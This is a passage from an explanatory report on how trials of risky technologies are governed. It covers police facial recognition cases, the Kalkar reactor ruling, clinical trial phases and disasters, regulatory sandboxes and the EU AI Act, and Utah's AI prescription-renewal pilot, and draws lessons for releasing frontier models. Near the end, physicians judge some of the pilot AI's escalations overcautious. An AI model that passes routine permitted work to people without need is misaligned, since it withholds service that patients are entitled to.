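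The force could not recover the missing number because the system had deleted the unmatched faces. Its lawyer told the judges this, and they accepted it. The deletion they had praised as a crucial protection for privacy had also destroyed the evidence that would have shown whether the system treated people equally. Anyone designing a trial faces this conflict, because an operator that records less about the people exposed to its system can learn less about what happened to them.

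The judges did not treat the conflict as an excuse. They said the software might still have a built-in bias and somebody needed to test for it. This testing does not have to happen on the street. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes how NIST, an American standards agency, tested 127 commercial algorithms on more than 24 million images. NIST found that accuracy varied with age, sex and ethnicity, and varied greatly between products. A force can use such tests to compare error rates before it uses the software on the public.

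South Wales Police also relied on the manufacturer's statement that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities. The manufacturer would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable, but held that the force could not discharge its own duty by relying on details its supplier kept secret. The force's other defence, that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, also failed. People make mistakes too when they identify strangers, and the force learned nothing about the software from the check.

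The courts were more patient about the force's paperwork. A new data protection law required the force to have a suitable policy document, and the High Court doubted that its version was detailed enough. The court left the force to improve the document once the regulator had issued guidance, which the Court of Appeal thought entirely appropriate. The remedy was also mild. The judges declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not order them to stop, and both sides agreed that a declaration was all that was necessary.

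### What did the London trial set out to learn?

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran its own facial recognition trial at about the same time. It used the system ten times between 2016 and 2019, including at the Notting Hill Carnival, a shopping centre in Stratford and the centre of Romford. Fussey and Murray, a sociologist and a lawyer at the University of Essex, watched the last six deployments from start to finish. They sat in the control rooms, went to the briefings and read the force's legal documents.

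During those six deployments, the software produced 42 matches that could be analysed. Officers dismissed 16 after looking at the pictures. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the software had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

The press reported the figure of eight out of 42. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the force attacked the findings. Fussey and Murray had sent the force a draft before publication and offered a right of reply, which it did not use. The headline is a little unfair, because the software may have been right about some of the four people who got away, and officers rejected 16 of its doubtful matches before anyone on the street was affected. Even so, most of the people the police stopped had been wrongly matched.

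Officers were supposed to be a check on the software, but in some ways they were a weak one. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to colleagues before they had decided whether a match was credible, and each time officers tried to stop the person. At one deployment in Romford, officers on the street received the alerts on handheld devices. They often overruled the control room's decisions not to stop someone, but never its decisions to make a stop.

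Fussey and Murray mainly criticised the trial's design. The force said it wanted to find out when live facial recognition could be "a viable and effective policing tactic", but its method mostly measured the software's technical performance. The researchers found no clear plan for studying whether the system was useful to the police.

The purpose of a trial matters legally as well as scientifically, because a public body can't look for a less intrusive way to run a trial without knowing what it is for. If the aim was to measure how often the software recognised people, the force could have used volunteers. In Berlin, testers filled the watchlist with volunteers, and American evaluators had tested software in live conditions without any police response. The London Policing Ethics Panel made the same point in 2018, and said the force had not told the public that it had exhausted such alternatives.

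In April 2019, after the ten deployments were over, the Metropolitan Police ran a trial with only volunteers on the watchlist. Its evaluators told the researchers that the results were hard to translate into lessons for real policing. They may well have been right, but that supports live testing as a way to learn about policing, and the live trial had no clear plan for doing so. It did have a good plan for measuring accuracy, but the force had less need to involve the public for that.

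Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, explained the underlying confusion well to Parliament. He said the police tend to think of a trial as something you do before using a tool operationally, while he thought of it as a process that ends with a decision, based on the evidence gathered, about whether to go ahead. He thought there was too little evidence about matching faces in crowds, and that carefully designed trials on the public could provide it if the police published the results and submitted them to outside review. He also said that the Metropolitan Police had improved its methods as it went along.

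Mixing a trial with a police operation also made it doubtful that people had consented. The police put up signs and handed out leaflets, and at almost every deployment people could read a sign before they came into range of the camera. But they had very little time to decide, and the police were less clear about the purpose of the deployment and whom they were looking for. Avoiding the cameras could mean crossing the road or taking an 18-minute detour. The police sometimes treated this avoidance as suspicious, whereas in research someone who walks away has declined to take part.

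Fussey and Murray concluded that it was "highly possible" that a court would find the London trial unlawful, both because its legal basis was too vague and because the force had not shown that it was necessary. Two months later, the High Court rejected Bridges's claim against South Wales Police. Eleven months after that, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on legality, for reasons close to Fussey and Murray's, but found the South Wales trial proportionate. However, the court was not considering the London trial, and it never heard the argument about less intrusive alternatives on which much of their criticism rests.

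### After the trial

The Metropolitan Police kept using the technology, and in February 2024 the force's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. The brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers near London Bridge station doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted, but they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

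Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force asked for a pause while it reviewed its policy, accepting that some passages were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended. It published a new policy in September 2024. Thompson and Carlo amended their claim in November to challenge it, and in December the force agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over the original claim. The claimants used an analysis by a professor of operational research to argue that the new policy still let officers put cameras in virtually any busy part of London.

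In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld the policy, but they decided only whether it met the legality requirement. A policy can meet that requirement and still allow a great deal of surveillance, provided it does so clearly. Whether it allows too much is a question of proportionality, which the claimants chose not to raise.

The police have therefore learned from these two cases how to write rules for facial recognition, but not whether its regular use is worth the burden on the people it scans. The trials should have produced the evidence for that decision. In *Bridges* the judges weighed the benefits against that burden for two particular days, and in the 2026 case they did not weigh them at all. If someone brings a proportionality case, it will concern a general policy, so the judges may be willing to count everyone affected.

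### A reactor that was only a prototype

West Germany's constitutional judges had given more weight to experimental status four decades earlier, in a case about a much more dangerous experiment. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first partial permit to build a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The regional court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a hazardous technology, and the question went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided it in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

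The judges upheld the law. Parliament had made the basic decision to promote nuclear power in a formal statute, as the constitution required. It had not yet examined what an industry of fast breeders would mean, for instance for nuclear waste, but the judges did not object, because Kalkar was "only a prototype". Building it did not commit the country to building more, and its purpose was to help parliament decide whether to do so, in the 1990s at the earliest.

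Nobody could know in 1978 whether the technology would turn out useful or harmful. The judges said the decision therefore belonged to the legislature and the government, since a court had no legal criteria for making a better one. Lord Brown took much the same view in *Quila*. But the German judges attached the condition that the state had a duty to make every effort to recognise dangers in time, and said the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision if new developments called it into question.

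The German law on nuclear permits required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", without saying which precautions those were. The Federal Constitutional Court thought this vagueness made people safer, because fixed rules would go out of date, while a standard tied to current science would become more demanding as scientists learned more. In *Bridges*, the police lost because their rules were vague. The German law required officials to achieve the best possible protection and left them to work out how, whereas the South Wales policies let officers choose people and places without any standard for choosing them.

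The judges also considered residual risk, the danger that remains after every required precaution. The farmer could not demand a guarantee of absolute safety, because human knowledge doesn't allow one. The authorities could license a reactor even though they could not completely rule out an accident. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still where the possible harm was worse.

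The court gave no formula. As an illustration, suppose the authorities would accept a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of an accident that kills ten people. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 could be no more than one in ten million. This approach handles rare and serious harm much better than the reasoning in *Bridges*, because it starts from how bad the accident would be rather than how small the risk is to one neighbour.

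The prototype argument has its own weakness. Building one reactor instead of twenty limits spending and political commitment, and it reduces the chance that at least one will fail, but it does not make an accident at that one reactor less severe. The farmer faced the same risk whether Kalkar was the country's only fast breeder or the first of many.

The duty to look again was also hard to enforce. The judges left it to the "responsible political organs" to decide when a danger had become probable enough to require action, so the people who had approved the experiment would also decide whether it had gone wrong. In the end, others made the decision. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a German history of the project, builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the governing party in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power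 and the plant never got its operating permit. The project ended in March 1991 without the reactor ever having run, at the start of the decade in which parliament was supposed to learn from the prototype.

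## How do clinical trials decide who is exposed and when to go on?

The judges in the Kalkar case left it to politicians to decide when the experimental reactor had become too dangerous. A drug company has to write down what it would count as too dangerous before it gives a new drug to anyone, and a regulator can refuse to let the trial start. The drug must then pass a series of checkpoints as it moves from a few people to many, and several disasters have shown where those checkpoints can fail.

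### Before anyone takes the drug

Developers first test what a substance does to cells and tissue in the laboratory, then give it to animals in rising doses. Much of this work helps them choose the first human dose. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes how in its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*. Developers find the highest dose that caused no observable harm in the animals and convert it to a human equivalent. They also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect on a person. They then apply a safety factor that should account for how novel the drug is and how well the animal results apply to people. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose that researchers expect to be active.

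In the United States, the company next applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review the plan, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024). If the FDA has not objected by then and an ethics board has approved the trial, the company may begin.

### Three phases and a licence

eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, divides human testing into three phases:

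| Phase | Question | Usual number of people | What opens the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the drug do in the body, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | 20 to 80 | Enough knowledge of the drug's effects to design a sound Phase 2 |
| 2 | Does it work against a particular disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred | Preliminary evidence that it works |
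| 3 | Do its benefits outweigh its risks, and how should doctors prescribe it? | Several hundred to several thousand | The regulator's approval |

These sizes are customary but not required, and the phases may overlap. The early gates are fairly informal. After Phase 1, the company decides whether the results justify going on and submits a plan for the next study. The FDA can block that study, but it does not issue a certificate for completing Phase 1. The last gate is stricter because the company may not sell the drug until the FDA has accepted the evidence, a requirement lawyers call pre-market approval.

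Research continues after approval. *The Four Phases of Clinical Trials* (2016), from the clinical researchers' association ACRP, says these later studies look for long-term harm and for effects on groups that the earlier trials left out. They can also pick up harms that are too rare for a trial to detect. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, a Phase 3 trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of producing no such cases. The diabetes drug troglitazone was withdrawn from the market after reports of liver failure. Standard laboratory tests had not reliably detected the chemistry responsible, according to *Beyond Body Weight*.

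### What can three patients show?

Cancer researchers often run Phase 1 with the 3+3 design. They draw up a ladder of doses, define what counts as serious toxicity, and give three patients the lowest dose. What happens next depends on how many have a serious reaction:

- If none does, three new patients get the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three of them escape.
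- If two or more do, the escalation stops, and researchers look to a lower dose for Phase 2.

Suppose that a dose would seriously harm one patient in three. Each patient then has a two-in-three chance of escaping, and all three escape 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Exactly one has a serious reaction 44% of the time, and in 30% of those cases the next three patients all escape, which adds another 13%. The trial therefore moves up to a higher dose 43% of the time. The same calculation works for other rates:

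| True rate of serious toxicity | None of the first three harmed | Trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 73% | 91% |
| One in three | 30% | 43% |
| One in two | 13% | 17% |

The 3+3 design lets such a harmful dose through 43% of the time, but the next dose will probably harm more people and so is more likely to be stopped. If the next dose would harm one in two, the chance that both doses pass is only about 7%. Researchers therefore get several chances to notice a problem, provided that harm increases gradually with the dose and appears before the next patients are dosed. Two European trials, in 2006 and 2016, went wrong because those conditions did not hold.

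### Ten minutes apart

TGN1412 was an antibody that directly activated T cells, a type of immune cell. On 13 March 2006, staff at a private trials unit in the grounds of a London hospital gave it to six healthy men and gave salt water to two others, starting the infusions ten minutes apart. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the six men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Staff had started at least six of the eight infusions by the time the first headache could have begun.

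The men's immune systems had released large amounts of signalling molecules called cytokines. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. One spent 21 days in intensive care, but all survived.

The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals, according to *Why statistical inference from clinical trials*. Tests on the same batch found no contamination, and the authorities found no error in how staff had given the drug. Suntharalingam and colleagues wrote that the animal studies had not shown this kind of reaction, but a later review, *TGN1412*, says monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution. It also says the developers had done too few tests on human cells.

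CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group recommended that researchers in trials of this type give the first dose to one person and wait before treating anyone else. The EMA now expects this for every group in an early trial, unless the researchers can justify doing otherwise. They may give another person a placebo at the same time, but they must review the results before dosing the rest of the group. If the London unit had waited a day after the first dose, one man would probably have become critically ill instead of six.

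### Five days later

In a trial in Rennes, France, the harm took days to appear. Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, which the Portuguese firm Bial apparently intended to treat nerve pain. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the brain's chemical messengers. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm. Others took a dose every day for ten days, and Biotrial raised the daily dose from one group to the next, from 2.5 mg to 5, 10, 20 and then 50 mg.

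On the evening of 10 January 2016, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition after five daily doses of 50 mg. The other five took their sixth dose at eight the next morning, without anyone waiting for the results of his brain scan.

He died. Of the other five, two left hospital with lasting coordination and memory problems, two recovered without apparent lasting effects, and one had no symptoms. These figures come from the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) of ANSM, the French medicines agency. The committee's experts examined the volunteers' records, and their findings differ from some accounts, which say that all five survivors suffered brain damage. ANSM had itself authorised the trial, and judging that decision was outside the committee's remit.

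The experts thought the starting dose of 0.25 mg was cautious. They criticised how Biotrial went on from there:

- Each early step had doubled the dose, but the last one, from 20 to 50 mg, multiplied it by two and a half. Common sense would suggest taking smaller steps as the dose gets higher.
- When the 50 mg group started, the latest measurements of the drug in people's blood came from the 10 mg group. This made it almost impossible to adjust the dose when the drug began to behave differently at higher levels.
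- Animal studies had suggested that the drug would fully block its target enzyme at between 10 and 40 mg. In people 5 mg was nearly enough, so the last group was taking about ten times the dose that could do any good. Biotrial did not revise its plan.
- The trial's stopping rule required severe reactions in four of the eight people in a group.

The EMA now says that one serious reaction to the drug should stop dosing in a trial on healthy volunteers. Under this rule, the five remaining volunteers would not have taken a sixth dose if someone had recognised the first man's illness as a possible reaction, but Biotrial initially thought it was not one.

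Treating one person first would have helped only if Biotrial had watched him for at least five days. The single 100 mg dose was falsely reassuring because the drug probably built up in the brain with repeated use. The committee accepted that the trial's protocol followed the rules in force, but complained of "the supremacy of rules over common sense".

The EMA wrote the first edition of its guideline after the TGN1412 trial and revised it after the Rennes trial, as *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* recounts. Researchers must now review one group's results before treating the next. They may lengthen the planned review if they find something worrying, but they need formal permission to shorten it.

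The Rennes accident also halted trials of other drugs that blocked the same enzyme. Nearly 18 months later, American and European regulators concluded that the harm was specific to this one drug. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, hundreds of people had taken related drugs without similar harm. Stopping those trials was a reasonable precaution, but it delayed research on drugs that did not share the problem.

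Disasters like these are uncommon. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* finds that researchers rarely report serious harm in studies of healthy people, at least outside trials of cancer drugs.

### Who can stop a trial?

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that nobody new may then receive the drug, and people already taking it must stop unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The trial can't resume until the agency agrees that the company has addressed those reasons.

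The FDA can impose a hold because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks, without having to prove that the drug is dangerous. So in an American drug trial, the company loses when nobody has the facts, whereas the judges in *Quila* disagreed about who should lose in that situation.

An extra ground for Phases 2 and 3 is that the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". London's Metropolitan Police would have had trouble meeting this standard, because it wanted to know whether facial recognition was an effective policing tactic but had no clear plan for finding out.

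The FDA does not apply this ground to Phase 1. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* records a commenter's objection, made while the rules were being drafted, that nobody can judge a study's safety without examining its scientific merits. The Rennes trial supports the objection, since flaws in its scientific plan made it unsafe.

If a hold does not solve the problem, the FDA can terminate the company's permission. The company must then end all its trials of the drug and recall or dispose of unused supplies, according to the eCFR.

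A regulator cannot watch every patient, so large trials usually have an independent data monitoring board, a small group of mostly doctors and statisticians who neither work for the company nor run the trial. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, but the board can find out. It compares the treatment groups at intervals and recommends whether to continue the trial. The company does not see the comparison, so it cannot change the trial to suit the results.

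A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for halting a trial. A trial needs one for good results as well as bad ones, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false success more likely. Researchers often accept a result if a useless drug would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. If a board applies that standard at five evenly spaced points in the trial, a useless drug will meet it at least once about 14% of the time.

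Many boards therefore require far stronger evidence to stop a trial at an early check than at a later one. Under one common rule, a board that checks the data five times stops at the first check only if chance alone would produce such a large difference about once in 200,000 trials. At the last check, the threshold is once in 24 trials. Boards usually require less evidence to stop if the drug appears to be doing harm.

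Durham Constabulary had no monitoring board for HART, its model for predicting reoffending. Such a board would presumably have asked why the force kept scoring suspects for years after it stopped adding people to its comparison.

### How many drugs get through?

Only 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, according to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from 2014 to 2023. Its figures imply that of every 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1, about 470 pass it, 132 also pass Phase 2, 72 also pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 67. The same dataset put the rate at 7.9% three years earlier, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*. The dataset covers 10,954 programmes, each of which tests one drug against one disease.

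Other estimates are higher. An FDA page for the public gives a Phase 1 pass rate of about 70%, compared with Norstella's 47%. Older data may explain some of the gap, because Norstella's own figure for 2006 to 2008 was over 75%. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives 10% as the usual benchmark for the whole process and warns that calculating success rates phase by phase can bias the result. IQVIA (2026) reported that success rates were holding steady and that 79 new substances reached patients in 2025. On any of these figures, roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never go on sale.

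The FDA itself refuses few drugs. Companies abandon most of them long before applying for approval, sometimes because a rival has a better product. But companies also know they'll have to show the FDA that a drug works, so one whose drug fails in Phase 2 has little reason to pay for Phase 3. If it didn't need FDA approval, it might try to sell the drug anyway.

Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate of the three phases, at 28%, and is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. By then the developer has spent years on the drug and has encouraging evidence from animals. This is a reason for caution about the defence of the Durham trial, which depended on an advance estimate of the chance that the tool would work, because developers of unproven products are often wrong about that chance.

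### When doctors do not know which treatment is better

Most large trials randomly assign patients to either the new drug or a comparison treatment. A doctor who knew which was better could hardly justify giving some patients the worse one. The standard defence of random assignment is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Benjamin Freedman, a philosopher, argued in 1987 that this uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group. A doctor who suspects one treatment is better may still enrol patients, as long as informed colleagues disagree. Once the evidence settles the disagreement, the trial has to stop.

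Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that requiring equipoise confuses research with treatment. They argued that a researcher is trying to learn something and should ask whether the trial exploits the people in it. Phase 1 trials support their objection. The six men given TGN1412 in London were healthy and could not benefit medically from it, so equipoise does not explain why anyone was entitled to give it to them. If the trial was justified, it was because the men had agreed to take part, the risk seemed low and the knowledge might help other people.

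Ebola tested these ideas in an emergency. In 2014 the disease was killing thousands of people in West Africa, there was no proven treatment, and a few drugs had worked in monkeys. A World Health Organization (WHO) panel concluded that doctors could ethically offer patients unproven treatments. The WHO later set out conditions for this "monitored emergency use":

- No proven treatment exists.
- Researchers cannot start a clinical trial immediately.
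- There is at least laboratory or animal evidence in the treatment's favour, and a scientific committee thinks the likely benefits outweigh the risks.
- The national authorities and an ethics committee approve.
- The clinic has the resources to keep the risks down.
- The patient consents.
- Doctors monitor what happens and share the results promptly.

This is the closest that medicine comes to deploying something without a trial, and the second condition makes it temporary. Doctors in the Democratic Republic of Congo began treating Ebola patients under these rules in 2018, and that November researchers there started a randomised trial of four drugs. One was ZMapp, which had looked promising in an earlier trial that was too small to be conclusive. In August 2019 the monitoring board recommended that the trial stop giving patients ZMapp and remdesivir, because patients on the other two drugs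 were clearly doing better. In the final results, about half the patients on ZMapp or remdesivir died within 28 days, compared with about a third of those on the other two.

Doctors might well have missed this with monitored emergency use alone. They would have seen about half of their ZMapp patients survive a disease that kills most people who catch it, and could reasonably have thought the drug was worth keeping. They needed a comparison to learn that patients on ZMapp were missing a better treatment. To protect such comparisons, the US FDA can put a hold on an uncontrolled study that draws patients away from a controlled one.

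An ordinary frontier release would not meet the WHO's conditions, because most people who want a new model can already use an older one, and the developer can usually arrange a trial first. A release might meet them in an emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks that only the new model could help stop.

### What would a frontier model need?

A drug trial is useful because patients later take the same product that the researchers tested. The FDA can put a trial on hold if the drug is not chemically stable enough to last through the tests. A developer can likewise keep a frontier model's parameters constant, but the model's behaviour also depends on the developer's standing instructions and filters, and on the tools that customers connect to it. The developer or a customer can change any of these in an afternoon. A trial tests the model together with these other parts, so a change to one of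 them may make the result out of date.

A developer can also set something like a dose by limiting how many people use a model, how much each person uses it, and whether it may act on other computers. But these limits do not predict harm as well as a drug's dose does. A thousand carefully chosen businesses may use a model for months without incident, and then one new customer may use it to attack a hospital's network. The 3+3 design relies on milder side effects at lower doses to warn of serious ones at higher doses, but a model may cause serious harm without any milder incidents first.

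A model can be easier to withdraw than a drug. Doctors could not remove TGN1412 from the men who had received it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every user within minutes. It cannot do this if it releases the model with open weights, because it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

The Ebola trial had a clearly defined outcome, whether each patient was alive after 28 days. A general-purpose model has no equivalent. Its developer can define outcomes for particular uses or dangers, such as how often customers get past the safeguards, but the results support conclusions only about those uses and dangers, while the model is sold for almost any use. Doctors also prescribe drugs for diseases that the trials did not cover, but they have medical training and can examine the patient.

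Developers can create comparison groups for some questions, for example by giving a model to a randomly chosen half of the teams in a company and comparing their work with that of the other half. Researchers did much the same with an algorithm for child-protection caseworkers. This method works less well for measuring harm to bystanders. If someone uses the model to defraud strangers, the victims are in neither group and may not know that a model was involved. Developers also lose the comparison group once everybody has access.

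Usually no outside body has the FDA's powers over a frontier model. In most countries the developer runs the trial, reads the results and decides whether to widen access. Drug companies also drop most failing drugs themselves, but they know that a regulator will examine any drug they try to sell. Some people want governments to approve AI models as they approve drugs. A developer could also agree by contract to accept an outside body's decision as binding.

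## What do sandboxes and temporary laws allow, and what have they taught?

Drug companies already have a procedure for testing new products on people. Other companies may find that the law leaves no room for a trial, because it was written on the assumption that a licensed human would do the work. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test such a product under supervision, with adapted or relaxed rules, for a limited time. Parliaments can also pass a temporary law that permits something for a few years and requires an evaluation before it expires. Either can give a trial the clear legal basis that South Wales Police lacked when it tested facial recognition.

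### Britain's sandbox for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. A new firm generally may not give investment advice or handle customers' money until the FCA has authorised it, and investors are wary of a firm that may never be authorised. In the sandbox, a firm could test its product on a limited number of real customers first.

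To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm had to show that its product was new, likely to benefit consumers and ready to test, and that it needed the sandbox to test it. The FCA could then grant a restricted authorisation, waive some of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action while the firm kept to agreed terms. The FCA and each firm agreed on what to tell customers and how to compensate them. Every firm also needed a plan for ending the test early without harming the people in it. According to the FCA's own 2017 review, 146 firms applied in the first two rounds, 50 got in and 41 went on to test.

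More than fifty countries have since opened sandboxes, and the best evidence on what they achieve still comes from Britain. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used firms' different entry dates to estimate the effect of entering. Firms raised 15% more capital after entry, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. The economists attribute this to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

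Some of the gain may come from the FCA's choice of firms. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) point out that better companies may be more likely to apply, and that the regulator may pick the better applicants. The FCA insisted that it did not "pick winners", but firms said in interviews that getting in had made them more credible with investors and customers. If admission works as a seal of approval, a firm can benefit before it has tested anything.

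All of these outcomes concern firms. A firm can raise money, survive for years and file patents while selling people a product that loses them their savings. To learn whether the sandbox made customers safer, a study would have to compare complaints and losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside it. The funding studies did not do this, so they show that sandboxes are good for start-ups but very little about whether they are a safe way to expose people to something unproven.

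### What the European Union permits

The EU's AI Act has two routes for testing a system on real people. One is the sandbox, covered in Articles 57 to 59. A company agrees on a plan with a national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. If a serious risk appears and can't be reduced enough, the authority can suspend or end the test. At the end, the company gets a report it can use as evidence that it complies with the Act.

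A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable to anyone it harms. Article 59 lets it reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for certain projects in the public interest, such as public health. It must keep the data in a separate environment, not use them to make decisions about the people concerned, and delete them afterwards.

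Articles 60 and 61 cover tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. They originally applied to a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. The company sends its plan to the authority, and if it hears nothing for 30 days it may usually go ahead, much like an American drug company that has applied to start a trial. The main conditions are:

- The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why.
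- Participants must give informed consent in advance, and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people must oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- After a serious incident the company must fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

The police may test without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, but then the test must not negatively affect the people involved. The police trials of facial recognition in Cardiff and London would have had difficulty meeting that condition, because officers stopped and sometimes arrested people based on the software's matches.

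Reversibility is the hardest condition for a general-purpose model to meet. An employer can reconsider an application that a hiring system rejected, but if a model helps someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital cannot undo the break-in by disregarding the model's output.

The original *Article 57* required each EU country to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, and the deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The amendments also postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. This weakens the incentive to enter a sandbox early, since a company gains little from relief from duties that do not yet apply to it.

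Other parts of the amendment allow wider testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists new provisions on real-world testing and sandbox access that took effect on 2 August 2026. One of them, *Article 60a*, covers products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as vehicles and aircraft.

These articles don't give a developer a sandbox for a frontier model as such. They cover AI systems, meaning products that people use. The Act regulates the general-purpose models inside those products separately, with duties that a code of practice spells out. One partial exception is that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises those models, may now set up its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a developer's chatbot might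 qualify.

Staged release also fits the Act poorly. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. But supplying a model to a few hundred chosen businesses probably already counts as putting it on the market. If so, the developer's full duties begin with the first small group of customers, and the Act does not distinguish the later stages of release.

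### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI do work that the law reserves for licensed people. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can make an agreement that sets aside a state rule for one company and one product, if the agency in charge of that rule approves. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does this mainly to gather evidence about whether the rule should change. The first term can last up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. The office can end an agreement at any time for any reason, and the ordinary rule then applies again.

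Its first medical pilot was with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the first of three phases, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues the renewal and a physician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check a random sample of renewals.

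Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, the board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a patient whose prescription is renewed without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that outside medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch.

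In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the AI office decided to encourage, but not require, Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. One reason was that human prescribers often work without the record too. Oswald and colleagues had defended Durham's risk-scoring tool in a similar way. The office acknowledged that the comparison with human prescribers is weak, because a doctor in an emergency department may not have the record but can examine the patient, and because a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

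The office's other reason was that what the state could learn from the pilot would probably outweigh the remaining risks, which is almost exactly the argument for experimental proportionality. A court might accept that reason if the data could answer the question. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

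That order makes sense for safety, but it leaves the pilot's main justification untested for a long time. The office and the company both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. The figure supports the pilot only if quicker renewals lead more people to take their medicine. To find out, the state would need to compare Doctronic's users with similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The office warns that people who choose the system may differ from those who don't.

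### How often did the doctors agree?

The first five months of results came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests |
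|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | Agreed | 655 |
| | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Passed the case on (280) | Agreed this was right | 193 |
| | Thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually approved the renewal. In total, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

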